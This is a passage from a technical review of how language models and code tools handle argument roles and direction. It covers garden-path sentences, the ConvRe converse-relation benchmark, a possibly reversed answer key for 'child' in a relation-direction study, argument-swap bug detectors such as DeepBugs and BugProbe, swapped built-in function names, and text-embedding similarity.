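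Two of the seven kinds of sentence directly test understanding of who did what. On doubly embedded sentences, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", people answered 32.3% correctly and GPT-5 98%. On sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", where the question is whether the barber climbed it, people scored 36.9% and GPT-5 100%. A third kind stacks negatives, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", and GPT-5 got 83% of those right. Its average over the three kinds was 93.7%, with reasoning effort set to low.

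The 98% is consistent with the CenterBench results because CenterBench asks about every noun, while Amouyal and colleagues ask only about the innermost clause, in this case whom the student liked. The answer is in the consecutive words "the teacher that the student liked", so a model can ignore the rest of the sentence.

The other four kinds are garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on them, but only one of the four is mainly about agents and patients. After "The chef hired last month worked overtime", the question is whether the chef hired someone. A reader who takes the first noun as the agent will say yes. GPT-5 answered 65% of these questions correctly, and 98% when the sentence said "which was hired". At high reasoning effort, its score on the original wording rose to 94%.

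Some of the other garden-path scores are weak evidence of whether a model misread the sentence. After "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the expected answer to whether the man hunted the deer is no. The control version, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", isn't misleading, yet GPT-5 scored 27% on such controls and people 19%. Evidently most readers assume that the man was hunting that deer, and the test counts this reasonable inference as an error, as with mutual kissing.

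These scores are better evidence of the kinds of errors models make than of what current models can do, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and the CenterBench models are older.

### How to separate plausibility from order-blindness

A model may answer that the bartender did the blending in "The cocktail blended the bartender" either because it ignores word order or because it processes the order correctly but its world knowledge overrides it.

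Suppose the model must choose between the bartender and the cocktail as its answer. As with any counterbalanced pair, if the model ignores word order, its accuracies on the plausible sentence and its reversal add up to 100%, for example 95% and 5%. A sum reliably above 100% shows that the model uses word order.

Let p be the pull of plausibility towards the bartender and s the pull of word order towards the correct answer, both measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "bartender" divided by that of "cocktail". If the two influences simply add up,

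- The bartender blended the cocktail: log-odds = p + s
- The cocktail blended the bartender: log-odds = p − s

A model that is right on 95% of the plausible sentences and 40% of the implausible ones has log-odds of 2.94 and 0.41 of giving the plausible answer. Half the sum gives p = 1.67, and half the difference gives s = 1.27. Word order strongly influences this model's answers even though it gets most implausible sentences wrong, whereas a model that ignores order has s = 0.

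The same reasoning applies to CenterBench, although its questions allow more than two answers. A model using only plausibility would get almost none of the easy implausible questions right, because the program paired every verb with an implausible noun. Claude without reasoning got 43.0% right at depth six. It may not have worked out the whole sentence, since a model that could handle only the first and last nouns would get two of the seven nouns right. But matching even those two to their verbs requires word order. Madhusudan and colleagues write of models that "abandon" structure, which is too strong for Claude but closer to accurate for DeepSeek-V3, which got 20.1%.

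A test can distinguish more kinds of error if it varies the grammatical construction as well as the plausibility. The table compares three imperfect readers. The last one ignores small words such as "was" and "by", accepts the order of the remaining words if it makes sense, and uses the grammar only if it doesn't.

| Sentence | Plausibility only | First noun is the agent | Small words dropped if the rest makes sense |
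|---|---|---|---|
| The bartender blended the cocktail | Right | Right | Right |
| The cocktail blended the bartender | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The cocktail was blended by the bartender | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The bartender was blended by the cocktail | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) ran a crossed test of this kind on seven models. They kept only constructions that a model handled well under normal conditions, then inserted sums between the words, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6". In one condition the model had to ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them while reading.

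GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini lost more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed near 100%. The errors followed the pattern in the table's last column and were most common in sentences such as "The chef sent the friend to the gift", which makes sense without "to". GPT-4o also failed often on passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". A model that ignored word order would have done no better on "The cocktail blended the bartender", which has the same content words. These models were using word order, but they neglected the small words that show how to interpret it. The other four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, lost about as much accuracy when they could ignore the sums, so the cluttered text alone may explain their errors.

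People showed a similar tendency. Their scores on plausible and implausible sentences differed by 2.5 points normally and by 6.4 points while they were solving sums, though only 14 participants remained after screening.

Length alone doesn't seem to have this effect. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) combined two levels of plausibility with eight constructions and three levels of memory load to build the sentences that Emura and Sugawara reused. They raised the load by adding clauses, which lowered accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences alike but didn't make the models rely more on plausibility. In CenterBench, the added clauses separate each noun from its verb, which may be why depth widened the gap there.

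Plausibility can also make a model look better at grammar than it is. In tests with the made-up verb "blorked", Wilson and Frank found that the models still did worse in the passive when the subjects were buildings and the objects vehicles, a combination that fits only rarer verbs such as "shelter". In their last experiment, the subjects were people and the objects drinks, so "blorked" could mean "drank". A model can then prefer the drink as the thing blorked because people drink beverages, even if it has not carried the roles over from the active sentences.

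## Telling a relation from its converse

Sentences can show who did what through word order, passive verbs and small words such as "by". In a knowledge graph, a database of links between things, each fact is a triple of the form (head, relation, tail), and only the order of the head and tail shows which way the relation runs. In Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, (Niels Bohr, child, Aage Bohr) means that Niels Bohr had a child called Aage. Swapping the head and tail would make Niels the child of Aage.

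W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, a standard for such data, calls the three parts of a triple the subject, predicate and object, and draws each triple as an arrow. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Dan Brickley quotes a note from the first version of the standard: "The direction of the arrow is important."

The triple (Aage Bohr, father, Niels Bohr) describes the same family tie in the opposite direction, although "father" and "child" are not exact converses. Semantic MediaWiki's *Inverse Properties* points out that the reverse of "father of" is "has male parent", not "son of", since daughters have fathers too.

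The arrow shows which item comes first, but a reader still has to know what the label means. "Aage, child, Niels" could mean "Aage's child is Niels" or "Aage is a child of Niels". Tennison (2009), in *naming properties and relations*, explains that when a label is a noun, people add "of" to turn the triple into a sentence, which reverses its meaning. She expected less trouble with pairs such as parent and child, where both directions have familiar names. On W3C's *RoleNoun*, a wiki page about such labels, "Sally father Joe" means that Joe is Sally's father. One contributor admits that he can never remember whether "capital" means "is capital of" or "has as its capital".

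### The same sentence with the markers swapped

A test can reverse the direction of a relation without changing a word of the sentence. *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations?* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses an older data set that marks two nouns in each sentence as e1 and e2 and includes the direction of their relation in the label. "Jack is the father of Jackson" has the label Father-Child(e1,e2) if Jack is e1, and Father-Child(e2,e1) if Jackson is e1. Lyu and colleagues made a second copy of the test set with the two markers swapped.

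They measured performance by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision P, the share of the model's uses of the label that are right, with recall R, the share of the label's items that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A BERT classifier scored 81.3% on the original test set and 7.7% on the swapped one. After the swap, it gave the same label to 79% of the items it had originally labelled correctly. It labelled both versions correctly for 3.3% of the sentences.

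BERT was probably not ignoring word order here. The original data always mark the earlier noun as e1, so a model can learn the direction from wording such as "caused by" without distinguishing the two markers. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same classifier on both versions of each training sentence, it scored 87.9% and 87.6% on the two test sets and got both versions right 87.7% of the time.

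Direction labels are also easy for people to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence in which a train crash (e1) "was caused by" a terrorist attack (e2), and give its label as Cause-Effect(e1,e2). Under the convention in their father-and-child example, that label makes the crash the cause, although in the sentence the cause is the attack.

### ConvRe

Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, reversed the meaning of the relation label. Their test, ConvRe, has 17 relations and 1,240 triples from existing knowledge graphs. They left out symmetric relations, such as "neighboring country", and relations whose argument types reveal the answer, such as "native language", where only one argument can be a language.

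Each question begins with a definition. In the ordinary version, (x, has part, y) means that x has a part called y, while in the converse version it means that y has a part called x. There are two tasks, each with two answer options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

- In Re2Text, the model gets an incomplete triple such as (?, has part, hilt) and chooses the English description that matches it. Under the ordinary definition the missing item is something that has a hilt, such as a sword. Under the converse definition it is something that belongs to a hilt.
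- In Text2Re, the model gets the description and chooses the triple.

The Text2Re scores of Flan-T5, a family of Google models with roughly 80 million to 11 billion parameters, show how performance changed with model size when the prompt contained no examples.

| Flan-T5 model | Ordinary definition | Converse definition | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.1% | 49.5% | 99.6 |
| Base | 51.2% | 50.2% | 101.4 |
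| Large | 77.3% | 21.2% | 98.5 |
| XL | 90.6% | 17.8% | 108.4 |
| XXL | 97.8% | 4.8% | 102.6 |

If a model ignored the definition and always used the usual meaning of "has part", it would get a converse question wrong exactly when it got the ordinary version right, so its two scores would add up to 100%. All five models came close to this. The smallest performed at about chance, while the largest applied the usual direction of each relation even when the prompt reversed it. GPT-4 resembled the larger Flan-T5 models, scoring 93.6% on the ordinary questions and 17.1% on the converse ones. Claude 1 was an exception, with 82.3% and 56.6%.

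A score of 4.8% is far below chance, so it does not indicate that a model is blind to word order. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger expectations from their training data. ConvRe therefore mainly tests whether a model will follow a definition that contradicts common usage.

Some models were using a simpler shortcut, choosing the answer that shared words with the triple. Qi and colleagues reworded some answers so that the right one no longer repeated the triple's words. In the full "has part" prompts in their appendix, only one of the two options contains the word "part". The table compares two crude strategies with two models' Re2Text scores.

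| Definition | Option with "part" | Picking the option with "part" | Using the usual meaning | Flan-T5 Base | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right answer | Right | Right | 84.6% | 98.7% |
| Ordinary | Wrong answer | Wrong | Right | 25.2% | 93.5% |
| Converse | Right answer | Right | Wrong | 73.0% | 22.7% |
| Converse | Wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong | 17.0% | 16.4% |

Flan-T5 Base fits the first strategy and GPT-4 the second. Flan-T5 Base probably did better than GPT-4 on the third row just by matching words, so that row alone is not good evidence that it understands converse relations better.

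Replacing the relation's familiar name with "relation R" weakened the bias towards its usual meaning. On a subset of the Text2Re questions, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 15.5% to 51.2% under the converse definition and stayed at about 94% under the ordinary one. Since 51.2% is only about chance, the name was only part of the problem. When given three worked examples with written reasoning and a warning to watch the order of the entities, GPT-4 scored 93.0% on the harder version of Re2Text, but only 52.7% on Text2Re. These results are for the GPT-4 and Claude of early 2023, and are little evidence of how models that now reason before answering would perform.

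### Five open models and 5,457 sentences

ConvRe gives the model a bare triple and a definition. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Efeoglu and Paschke returned to ordinary sentences and the usual meanings of the labels, using 5,457 sentences and 27 relation labels from FewRel and TekGen. According to *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification* (2021), FewRel has 700 Wikipedia sentences for each of 100 relations, with labels that a program took from Wikidata and people then checked.

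Efeoglu and Paschke asked two questions about each sentence. For example, one sentence describes a visit by "Niels Bohr and his son Aage". The head-to-tail question is "What is the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr in the sentence?", and the tail-to-head question swaps the names. The three options, in random order, are "child", "father" and an unrelated label, in this case "followed by". In half of the runs, each label came with a short description.

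They also varied the names to test whether the models' answers depended on facts about famous people learned in training. In the second version, a program replaced real names with invented ones, so Niels Bohr became Devin Rodriguez, but it missed some names, including Aage. The third version replaced the two people's names with XXX and YYY.

The five models had between about 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the original names, they had the following macro-F1 scores.

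| Source and direction | Descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B | Flan-T5 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewRel, head to tail | No | 24.7% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 37.7% | 36.6% |
| FewRel, tail to head | No | 67.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 52.9% | 47.7% |
| FewRel, head to tail | Yes | 47.3% | 14.4% | 24.9% | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| FewRel, tail to head | Yes | 50.5% | 11.8% | 69.6% | 67.5% | 48.5% |
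| TekGen, head to tail | No | 21.1% | 7.5% | 12.4% | 28.7% | 38.8% |
| TekGen, tail to head | No | 36.8% | 5.9% | 12.2% | 27.6% | 25.0% |
| TekGen, head to tail | Yes | 29.1% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 18.8% | 43.9% |
| TekGen, tail to head | Yes | 26.7% | 14.1% | 28.2% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Efeoglu and Paschke also scored each model separately on each pair of relations. On FewRel, the average of these 70 results was 35.0 from head to tail and 54.1 from tail to head, a gap far too large to be due to chance. On TekGen, the averages were 56.4 and 54.6, not a reliable difference. Descriptions raised the FewRel average from 42.5 to 46.7, which could be due to chance. Invented names lowered it by about 3 to 4 points and masked names by 4 to 5.

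The gap on FewRel could reflect a preference for one answer word rather than a difference in how hard the two directions are to understand. A model that ignored the direction of the question but preferred "father" to "child" would be wrong only where "child" is the expected answer.

In the seven FewRel comparisons where the model scored above 20% both ways, the two scores add up to between 84 and 99.5. If they were accuracies, a model that gave the same answer to both questions and never chose the unrelated label would total 100. They are F1 scores, so this is only a rough check, but the models could have reached these sums without using direction. The share of sentences for which a model answers both questions correctly, which Lyu and colleagues reported in 2021, would be far more informative.

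### Which way "child" points

Another possible explanation for the sums is that the answer key is unreliable. For the question about the relation from Aage to Niels Bohr, the expected answer is "child". The description that Efeoglu and Paschke supply for "child" begins "subject has object as biological, foster, and/or adoptive child". If Aage, as the starting point, is the subject, "child" would mean that Niels is Aage's child, which is false. The right answer by the supplied descriptions is "father", described as "male parent of the subject", because Niels is Aage's father.

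The supplied descriptions match Wikidata's convention. CityGraph's *child (P40)*, a copy of the Wikidata entry, lists "has child" and "parent of" as alternative names for "child", and CityGraph's *father (P22)* lists "child of" and "is son of" for "father". The answer key follows the other reading, in which Aage "is a child of" Niels, so it contains the "of" that Tennison warned about.

Efeoglu and Paschke reverse both questions consistently, so a model that followed the descriptions exactly would get both wrong.

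| Way of answering | From Aage to Niels (expected: child) | From Niels to Aage (expected: father) | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supplied descriptions | Father | Child | 0 of 2 |
| Adds "of" to the label | Child | Father | 2 of 2 |
| Ignores direction, prefers "father" | Father | Father | 1 of 2 |
| Ignores direction, prefers "child" | Child | Child | 1 of 2 |
| Gives no usable answer | None | None | 0 of 2 |

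If every item worked this way, the model that followed the descriptions would have a macro-F1 of zero in both directions. The paper prints the key for only this one sentence, in several versions, so the share of reversed items is unknown. Call that share q, and suppose that a model follows the descriptions with probability a and otherwise picks the converse. Its accuracy is

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

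With a = 0.95, the model scores 95% if no items are reversed, 50% if half are, and 5% if all are. Without knowing q, we can't tell from the score how well the model handles direction. This mistake is less likely with labels such as "part of" and "followed by", which contain a word that fixes their direction, than with "child", which is the label of 988 of the benchmark's sentences.

The way Efeoglu and Paschke built the key may have caused the reversal. They looked up every pair of names in Wikidata with a query that searches in both directions at once. For Aage and Niels, it should find "father" running from Aage to Niels and "child" running from Niels to Aage. But the printed query returns both results with Aage as the starting point and Niels as the end point, so its output doesn't show which label ran which way. The paper reports a later check of the directions against Wikidata but doesn't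 describe it in detail, so it is unclear whether the query caused the reversal.

### What scores near zero could mean

Without descriptions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.92% and 2.72% on the two FewRel directions. We would expect a model to get both directions wrong if it used Wikidata's meaning of "child" while the answer key used the opposite one. Like any score far below chance, these would suggest that the model is sensitive to direction. This explanation is only an inference from two totals, because the paper doesn't report how often the model chose each option.

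Unusable answers could produce the same totals. Efeoglu and Paschke do not say how they scored replies that named no option or gave a letter in an unexpected format. If the scoring program treated every unfamiliar reply as an extra label, each extra label would add a zero to the macro-F1 average and could pull it towards zero even when many answers were right. A strong preference for the unrelated option would also produce the same totals.

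Two further results make a problem with the answers' format seem more likely than a reversed reading. First, the descriptions spell out the Wikidata convention, so a model already following it should have stayed at zero when given them. Instead, Qwen2.5 rose to 24.9% and 69.6%. Second, the 69.6% fell to 14.4% when invented names replaced the real ones, but only to 53.4% when XXX and YYY did. There is no obvious reason for a model's understanding of "child" to depend on whether the father is called Niels Bohr or Devin Rodriguez, but small changes to a prompt can easily change how a model words its reply. Mistral 7B also scored about 2% in both directions without descriptions, and it and Qwen2.5 had the lowest scores on TekGen too, where "child" is not among the listed relations.

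A reversed reading may still have contributed. Counting how often each model answered "child", "father", "followed by" or something else would distinguish these explanations without a new experiment.

### Stating the direction

People have had the same trouble with direction labels as these models may have had. SKOS, a W3C standard for organising concepts from general to specific, has a relation called "broader". Booth (2008), in *SKOS comment*, reported searching a draft of the standard for several minutes without finding out whether a or b was the broader concept in "a broader b". He asked for a sentence to clarify this. The finished standard, W3C's *SKOS Reference*, specifies that B is the broader concept in the triple "A broader B".

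A test of relation direction needs a sentence in every prompt defining the label's direction, and an answer key that follows that definition. For the Bohr question, the sentence could be "The relation from A to B is 'child' if B is A's child." Labels with verbs, which Tennison recommends, make the direction even clearer, so "has child" and "is child of" are safer than "child".

ConvRe shows that stating a convention may not be enough, since GPT-4 mostly disregarded definitions that went against common usage. The convention should therefore match the most natural reading of the label, and the test-builder should check that the model follows it. One way to check is to have the model rewrite triples with made-up names as sentences. If it turns (Dax, has child, Wug) into "Dax is the child of Wug", it has reversed the relation.

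A second check avoids labels by offering complete sentences as answers, such as "Aage is the son of Niels" and "Niels is the son of Aage". If a model chooses correctly between these but fails the version with labels, either it interpreted the sentence correctly but the label incorrectly, or the answer key is wrong. About twenty pairs would be enough to detect a consistent reversal, because random guessing between two labels would get twenty independent questions all wrong only about once in a million tries.

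## Swapped arguments in program code

A label such as "child" can be read in either direction, but in program code a function's definition fixes the role of each argument. Suppose `copy(source, target)` copies the first file onto the second. The names `source` and `target` are the function's parameters, and the values passed in a call are its arguments. `copy(draft, backup)` overwrites the backup, while `copy(backup, draft)` overwrites the draft. The two calls contain the same tokens, and running them shows what each one does, so a test needs no human raters.

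The test must include the function's definition, because conventions for argument order differ. Python's standard copying function takes the source first, while `memcpy` in C takes the destination first. Some functions, such as `max(a, b)`, are symmetric. Python also lets a programmer write `copy(target=backup, source=draft)`, where the order makes no difference because each argument is labelled with its role, as a noun is by a case ending. Das, Aman and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations*, found that 9.1% of 7.1 million Python calls name all their arguments this way.

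A function's definition alone determines what a call does, but it doesn't show what the programmer intended. `copy(backup, draft)`, which copies the backup over the draft, is a mistake if the programmer meant to save the draft, but correct if they meant to restore an old version. A test can therefore cover either what a call does or whether it is a mistake, which a reader usually has to guess from the names. Most research on swapped arguments is about detecting mistakes.

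### Finding mistakes from names

In *DeepBugs*, Pradel and Sen (2018) trained a program to find swapped arguments in JavaScript. Real mistakes are too rare to collect in large numbers, so they created artificial ones. They took function calls from 150,000 files, kept each original as a correct example, and swapped its first two arguments to make an incorrect one. The Word2Vec algorithm gave every name a vector based on the tokens that usually surround it, so that names like "err" and "error" would have similar vectors. A small neural network then received the vectors for the function and its arguments, each in a fixed slot, and estimated the probability that the call was wrong.

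DeepBugs classified 94.7% of unseen examples correctly with learned vectors for names and 93.9% with random ones, so the similarities between names helped only a little. The network could apparently achieve most of its accuracy by learning where particular names usually go.

DeepBugs did less well on unaltered code. Of its 50 highest-ranked swap warnings, 23 pointed to real mistakes, such as `setTimeout(delay, fn)`, where the function should come first. Poorly chosen names caused most of the false alarms across the three kinds of mistake that Pradel and Sen studied.

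A detector can score well on artificial examples and still raise many false alarms on real code, because half of the artificial examples contain a swap, while very few real calls do. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of correct calls and 95% of swapped calls, and one call in 1,000 is swapped. Among 100,000 calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 swaps but also flag 4,995 correct calls, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would identify actual swaps.

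*Out of Sight, Out of Place* (Scott, Ranieri and colleagues, 2020) presents SWAPD, a checker for C and C++ that detects swapped arguments using rules and statistics instead of a neural network. It splits names into parts and compares the arguments with the parameters. For example, the function `kill(pid, sig)` takes a process number and then a signal, but the text editor xvile contained the call `kill(SIGKILL, cpid)`. SWAPD splits `SIGKILL` into "sig" and "kill", and `cpid` into "c" and "pid", so the first argument matches the second parameter and the second argument matches the first.

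If this comparison finds nothing, or the parameter names are unavailable, SWAPD uses a database built from 6,541 projects. The database records how many projects use each word in each position of a given function. SWAPD may issue a warning when two words are each more than five times as common in the other's position as in their own.

SWAPD issued 402 warnings on 417 million lines of code. The researchers checked 231 of these by hand and judged 154, or 67%, to be real mistakes, though some of the people checking had built SWAPD. Without filters for deliberate swaps, about 75% of the checked warnings were false. One filter drops a warning if a word such as "flip" or "rotate" appears near the call.

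Scott and colleagues chose not to test SWAPD on artificial swaps because deliberate swaps far outnumber mistakes in real code. For example, a programmer may write `glVertex3f(x, z, y)` to use a different coordinate system. They argue that DeepBugs is unlikely to learn to distinguish deliberate swaps from mistakes, since it is trained with every artificial swap labeled as an error and without most of the surrounding code.

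### The 2026 study of argument-swap bugs

Das and colleagues returned to artificial swaps in September 2026 with a detector called BugProbe. They took 1,685,622 calls from 1,000 popular Python projects and made a swapped copy of each, giving 3,371,244 examples. Like DeepBugs, BugProbe combines Word2Vec with a small classifier, but it uses more of the surrounding code. For each argument, it averages the vectors of nearby tokens, of earlier lines that mention the same name, and of the structure that contains the call. It does not need the function's definition, which is in a different file for 89% of calls.

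BugProbe classified 91.1% of the examples correctly, compared with 81.8% for a Python version of DeepBugs. A simple comparison of argument and parameter names caught 94.5% of the swaps but accepted only 69.0% of the correct calls, for an average of about 82%. When Das and colleagues replaced BugProbe's Word2Vec vectors with vectors from CodeBERT, a masked language model trained on code and ordinary text, accuracy fell to 81.0%.

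The 91.1% may be too high because Das and colleagues made the swapped examples by taking each argument's context from the original code and exchanging the two contexts. A window of ten tokens on either side of the second argument can extend further right than a window around the first, so a classifier might detect the exchange from the windows alone. Consistent with this, accuracy was 62.1% with only the tokens around the arguments but 89.9% with the tokens around the function name as well, even though the arguments' windows would usually include that name already.

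A second test avoids this problem. Das and colleagues found 55 real mistakes that developers later corrected, and tested the models on both versions of each call as they appeared in the code. BugProbe classified 80.9% of these 110 calls correctly, while DeepBugs classified 53.6% correctly, hardly better than the 50% expected from an order-blind model. The paper doesn't give a score by pair, but its figures imply that BugProbe classified both versions correctly for 34 to 41 of the 55 mistakes, and DeepBugs for 4 to 22.

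BugProbe's false alarms often involved related names such as `width` and `height` or `x` and `y`. These names appear in such similar code that the context gives little indication of which should come first. BugProbe tended to miss swaps when the names were generic, such as `a`, `b`, `val` or `data`. A human reader might miss those too, since nothing in `copy(a, b)` shows which file the programmer wanted to keep.

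### Which of these systems are language models

DeepBugs, SWAPD and BugProbe are not language models, so their errors are not evidence about how language models handle swapped arguments. Das and colleagues leave a comparison with large language models to future work.

| System | How it judges a call | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepBugs | Word2Vec vectors for names, small neural network | No |
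| SWAPD | Hand-written rules and usage counts | No |
| BugProbe | Word2Vec vectors for surrounding code, small neural network | No |
| BugProbe with CodeBERT | Vectors from a language model, small neural network | In part |

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, trained a transformer called GREAT to locate and repair bugs rather than to predict text. It located 65.5% of randomly inserted argument swaps but only 24.3% of real ones. A graph network located more of both but also did worse on real swaps (33.2%) than on inserted ones (85.0%). In popular Python packages, only 19 of 1,000 warnings, across all bug types, pointed to real bugs.

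*Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) provides more direct evidence about language models. It reports how well CodeBERT and a related model, GraphCodeBERT, filled in a hidden operator after its two operands were swapped. `a < b` means the same as `b > a`, so the correct answer after the swap is the converse of the original operator. The models were right more than 80% of the time on the original code and more than 60% of the time after the swap. A model that ignored order could get only one of the two versions right, so these scores suggest some sensitivity to order, though symmetric operators such as `==` would make the test easier.

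### Exchanging the names of two functions

A Python program can change what built-in names refer to. Normally, `len` returns the length of an object and `print` displays an object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two, so displaying the length of `x` now requires `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` displays `x` itself and then causes an error.

These two expressions contain the same tokens in a different order, like an inverted-argument pair. But the exchange also changes what the names mean, just as ConvRe redefined "has part". The task therefore tests whether a model applies a redefinition, and a model could fail it even if it is fully sensitive to word order.

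Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, built 1,000 problems from real Python functions. Each prompt contained a line that swapped two built-in names, followed by the function's first line and a description of its purpose. They compared the probabilities of two continuations, the original code and a version with the names swapped to match the prompt. Every model they tested gave the original code a higher probability in every case, even though the swap had made that code wrong.

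Larger models in the GPT-3 and OPT families preferred the wrong version more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. CodeGen models, which had extra training on code, changed little with size, and Flan-T5 showed no clear trend. Each family had only a few sizes, so these trends are rough. The first GPT-3 models also failed when the swapped functions came from the projects themselves or from external libraries, but they preferred the wrong version less strongly. This fits the idea that patterns learned more strongly in training are harder to override.

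Miceli-Barone and colleagues also asked chat models to choose which of two programs was more likely to be correct. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4%, where guessing would give 50%. A high probability for the usual code could be a good prediction of what programmers write, since they almost never exchange `len` and `print`, but that doesn't explain wrong answers about which program is correct. In a separate conversation, ChatGPT correctly explained what the exchange did but still answered with `print(len(x))`.

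### Newer models and redefined symbols

In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (2025), Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani repeated the multiple-choice version on newer models. GPT-4o-mini scored 1.65% and GPT-4.1-nano 2.80%, rising to 1.90% and 14.35% when they were asked to reason step by step. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. The failure is therefore not a general limit of transformer language models.

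Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested a similar ability by swapping the meanings of symbols, such as `+` with `-` and `<` with `>`. The prompt stated the new rules formally, and the model had to work out the final values of a program's variables. In another version, they replaced the symbols with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen. The table gives accuracy on 162 programs adapted from human-written code, with the rules written in one of two notations.

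| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, asked to reason | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Llama could follow unfamiliar rules for more than half the programs, so its score of 3% must largely reflect a tendency to fall back on the usual meanings. The stronger models did this much less, although the notation could greatly affect their scores. With the other notation, QwQ scored only 7% on exchanged meanings. On long, machine-generated programs, even Gemini fell from 69% to 26% with the notation used in the table.

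A later study, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), found the opposite effect of unfamiliar symbols. On human-written programs, exchanged meanings lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and unfamiliar symbols by 32. The models had to predict a program's exit code, the number it returns when it stops. A model can sometimes get that number right despite an earlier mistake. This may explain the smaller drop for exchanged meanings, but not the larger drop for unfamiliar symbols.

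### Names as plausibility cues

Descriptive names in code give a model clues to meaning, as plausibility does in a sentence about a bartender and a cocktail. A model can guess what `copy(draft, backup)` does without consulting the definition, because people usually copy drafts to backups. Neutral names remove this clue, just as XXX and YYY hid the identities of Niels and Aage Bohr. For this reason, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the variable names in their human-written programs with random strings. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) used each programming task twice, once with its descriptive function name and once with a neutral placeholder, because a descriptive name can strongly influence a model's answer.

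DeepBugs' random vectors did not make the names neutral in this sense, because each name still had its own vector and the network could learn that `err` usually comes before `res`. A bug detector needs names to infer what the programmer intended, so neutral names would leave it with little evidence. Neutral names are suitable for testing whether a model can determine what a call does, provided the model has the definition.

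A small set of functions can show whether a model relies on names or on the definition. All three functions below divide their first argument by their second, so (2, 8) gives 0.25 and (8, 2) gives 4.

| Definition | Result for (2, 8) | Answer if "share" means part divided by whole |
|---|---|---|
| `share(part, whole)` returns `part / whole` | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| `f(a, b)` returns `a / b` | 0.25 | No cue |
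| `share(whole, part)` returns `whole / part` | 0.25 | 4 |

An order-blind model gets at most one of (2, 8) and (8, 2) right under any of the definitions. A model that relies on the name "share" gets both right under the first definition and both wrong under the third. If it also gets both right with `f`, it can use the order of the arguments, and its errors under the third definition come from the misleading name.

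## Reversals and the similarity scores of text embeddings

The models in the earlier tests gave an answer, a label or a probability. An embedding model instead turns a whole text into one vector, a list of numbers, and a program can then compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Search engines use this method to find passages, and filters use it to spot duplicates. A difference in who did what to whom affects the comparison only if it changes the vector enough.

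### How two texts become one number

Most embedding models are transformers with further training on pairs of related texts. The network first produces a vector h(t) for each of the T tokens, and then has to reduce these vectors to one. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, describe the two standard ways of doing so:

- averaging: h = (h(1) + … + h(T)) / T
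- last token: h = h(T)

Programs usually compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For text embeddings, the value lies between 0 and 1 in practice, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025).

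*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) points out that if a model averages one fixed vector per word, every reordering of the same words has the same vector. "The dog bit the man" and its reversal therefore have a similarity of exactly 1. In a transformer that has position information, the average changes a little when the words are reordered. In the toy network that illustrated the causal mask, the three output vectors average (0.71, 0.86) for "dog bit man" and (0.45, 1.41) for "man bit dog", and the cosine between these averages is 0.93.

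The vectors of real models also depend on word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compared texts with shuffled copies of themselves. With vectors from the language model T5, the similarity was 0.91 when blocks of eight words were shuffled and 0.73 when all the words were shuffled. BERT's figures were almost the same. But swapping two arguments changes the word order much less than shuffling every word, so the similarity would probably stay high.

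### Why a reversal can score higher than a paraphrase

The simplest embedding is a list of word counts. The table compares "The dog bit the man" with three other sentences. Overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

| Sentence | Same meaning? | Overlap | Cosine of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
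| The man bit the dog | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The man was bitten by the dog | Yes | 0.43 | 0.76 |
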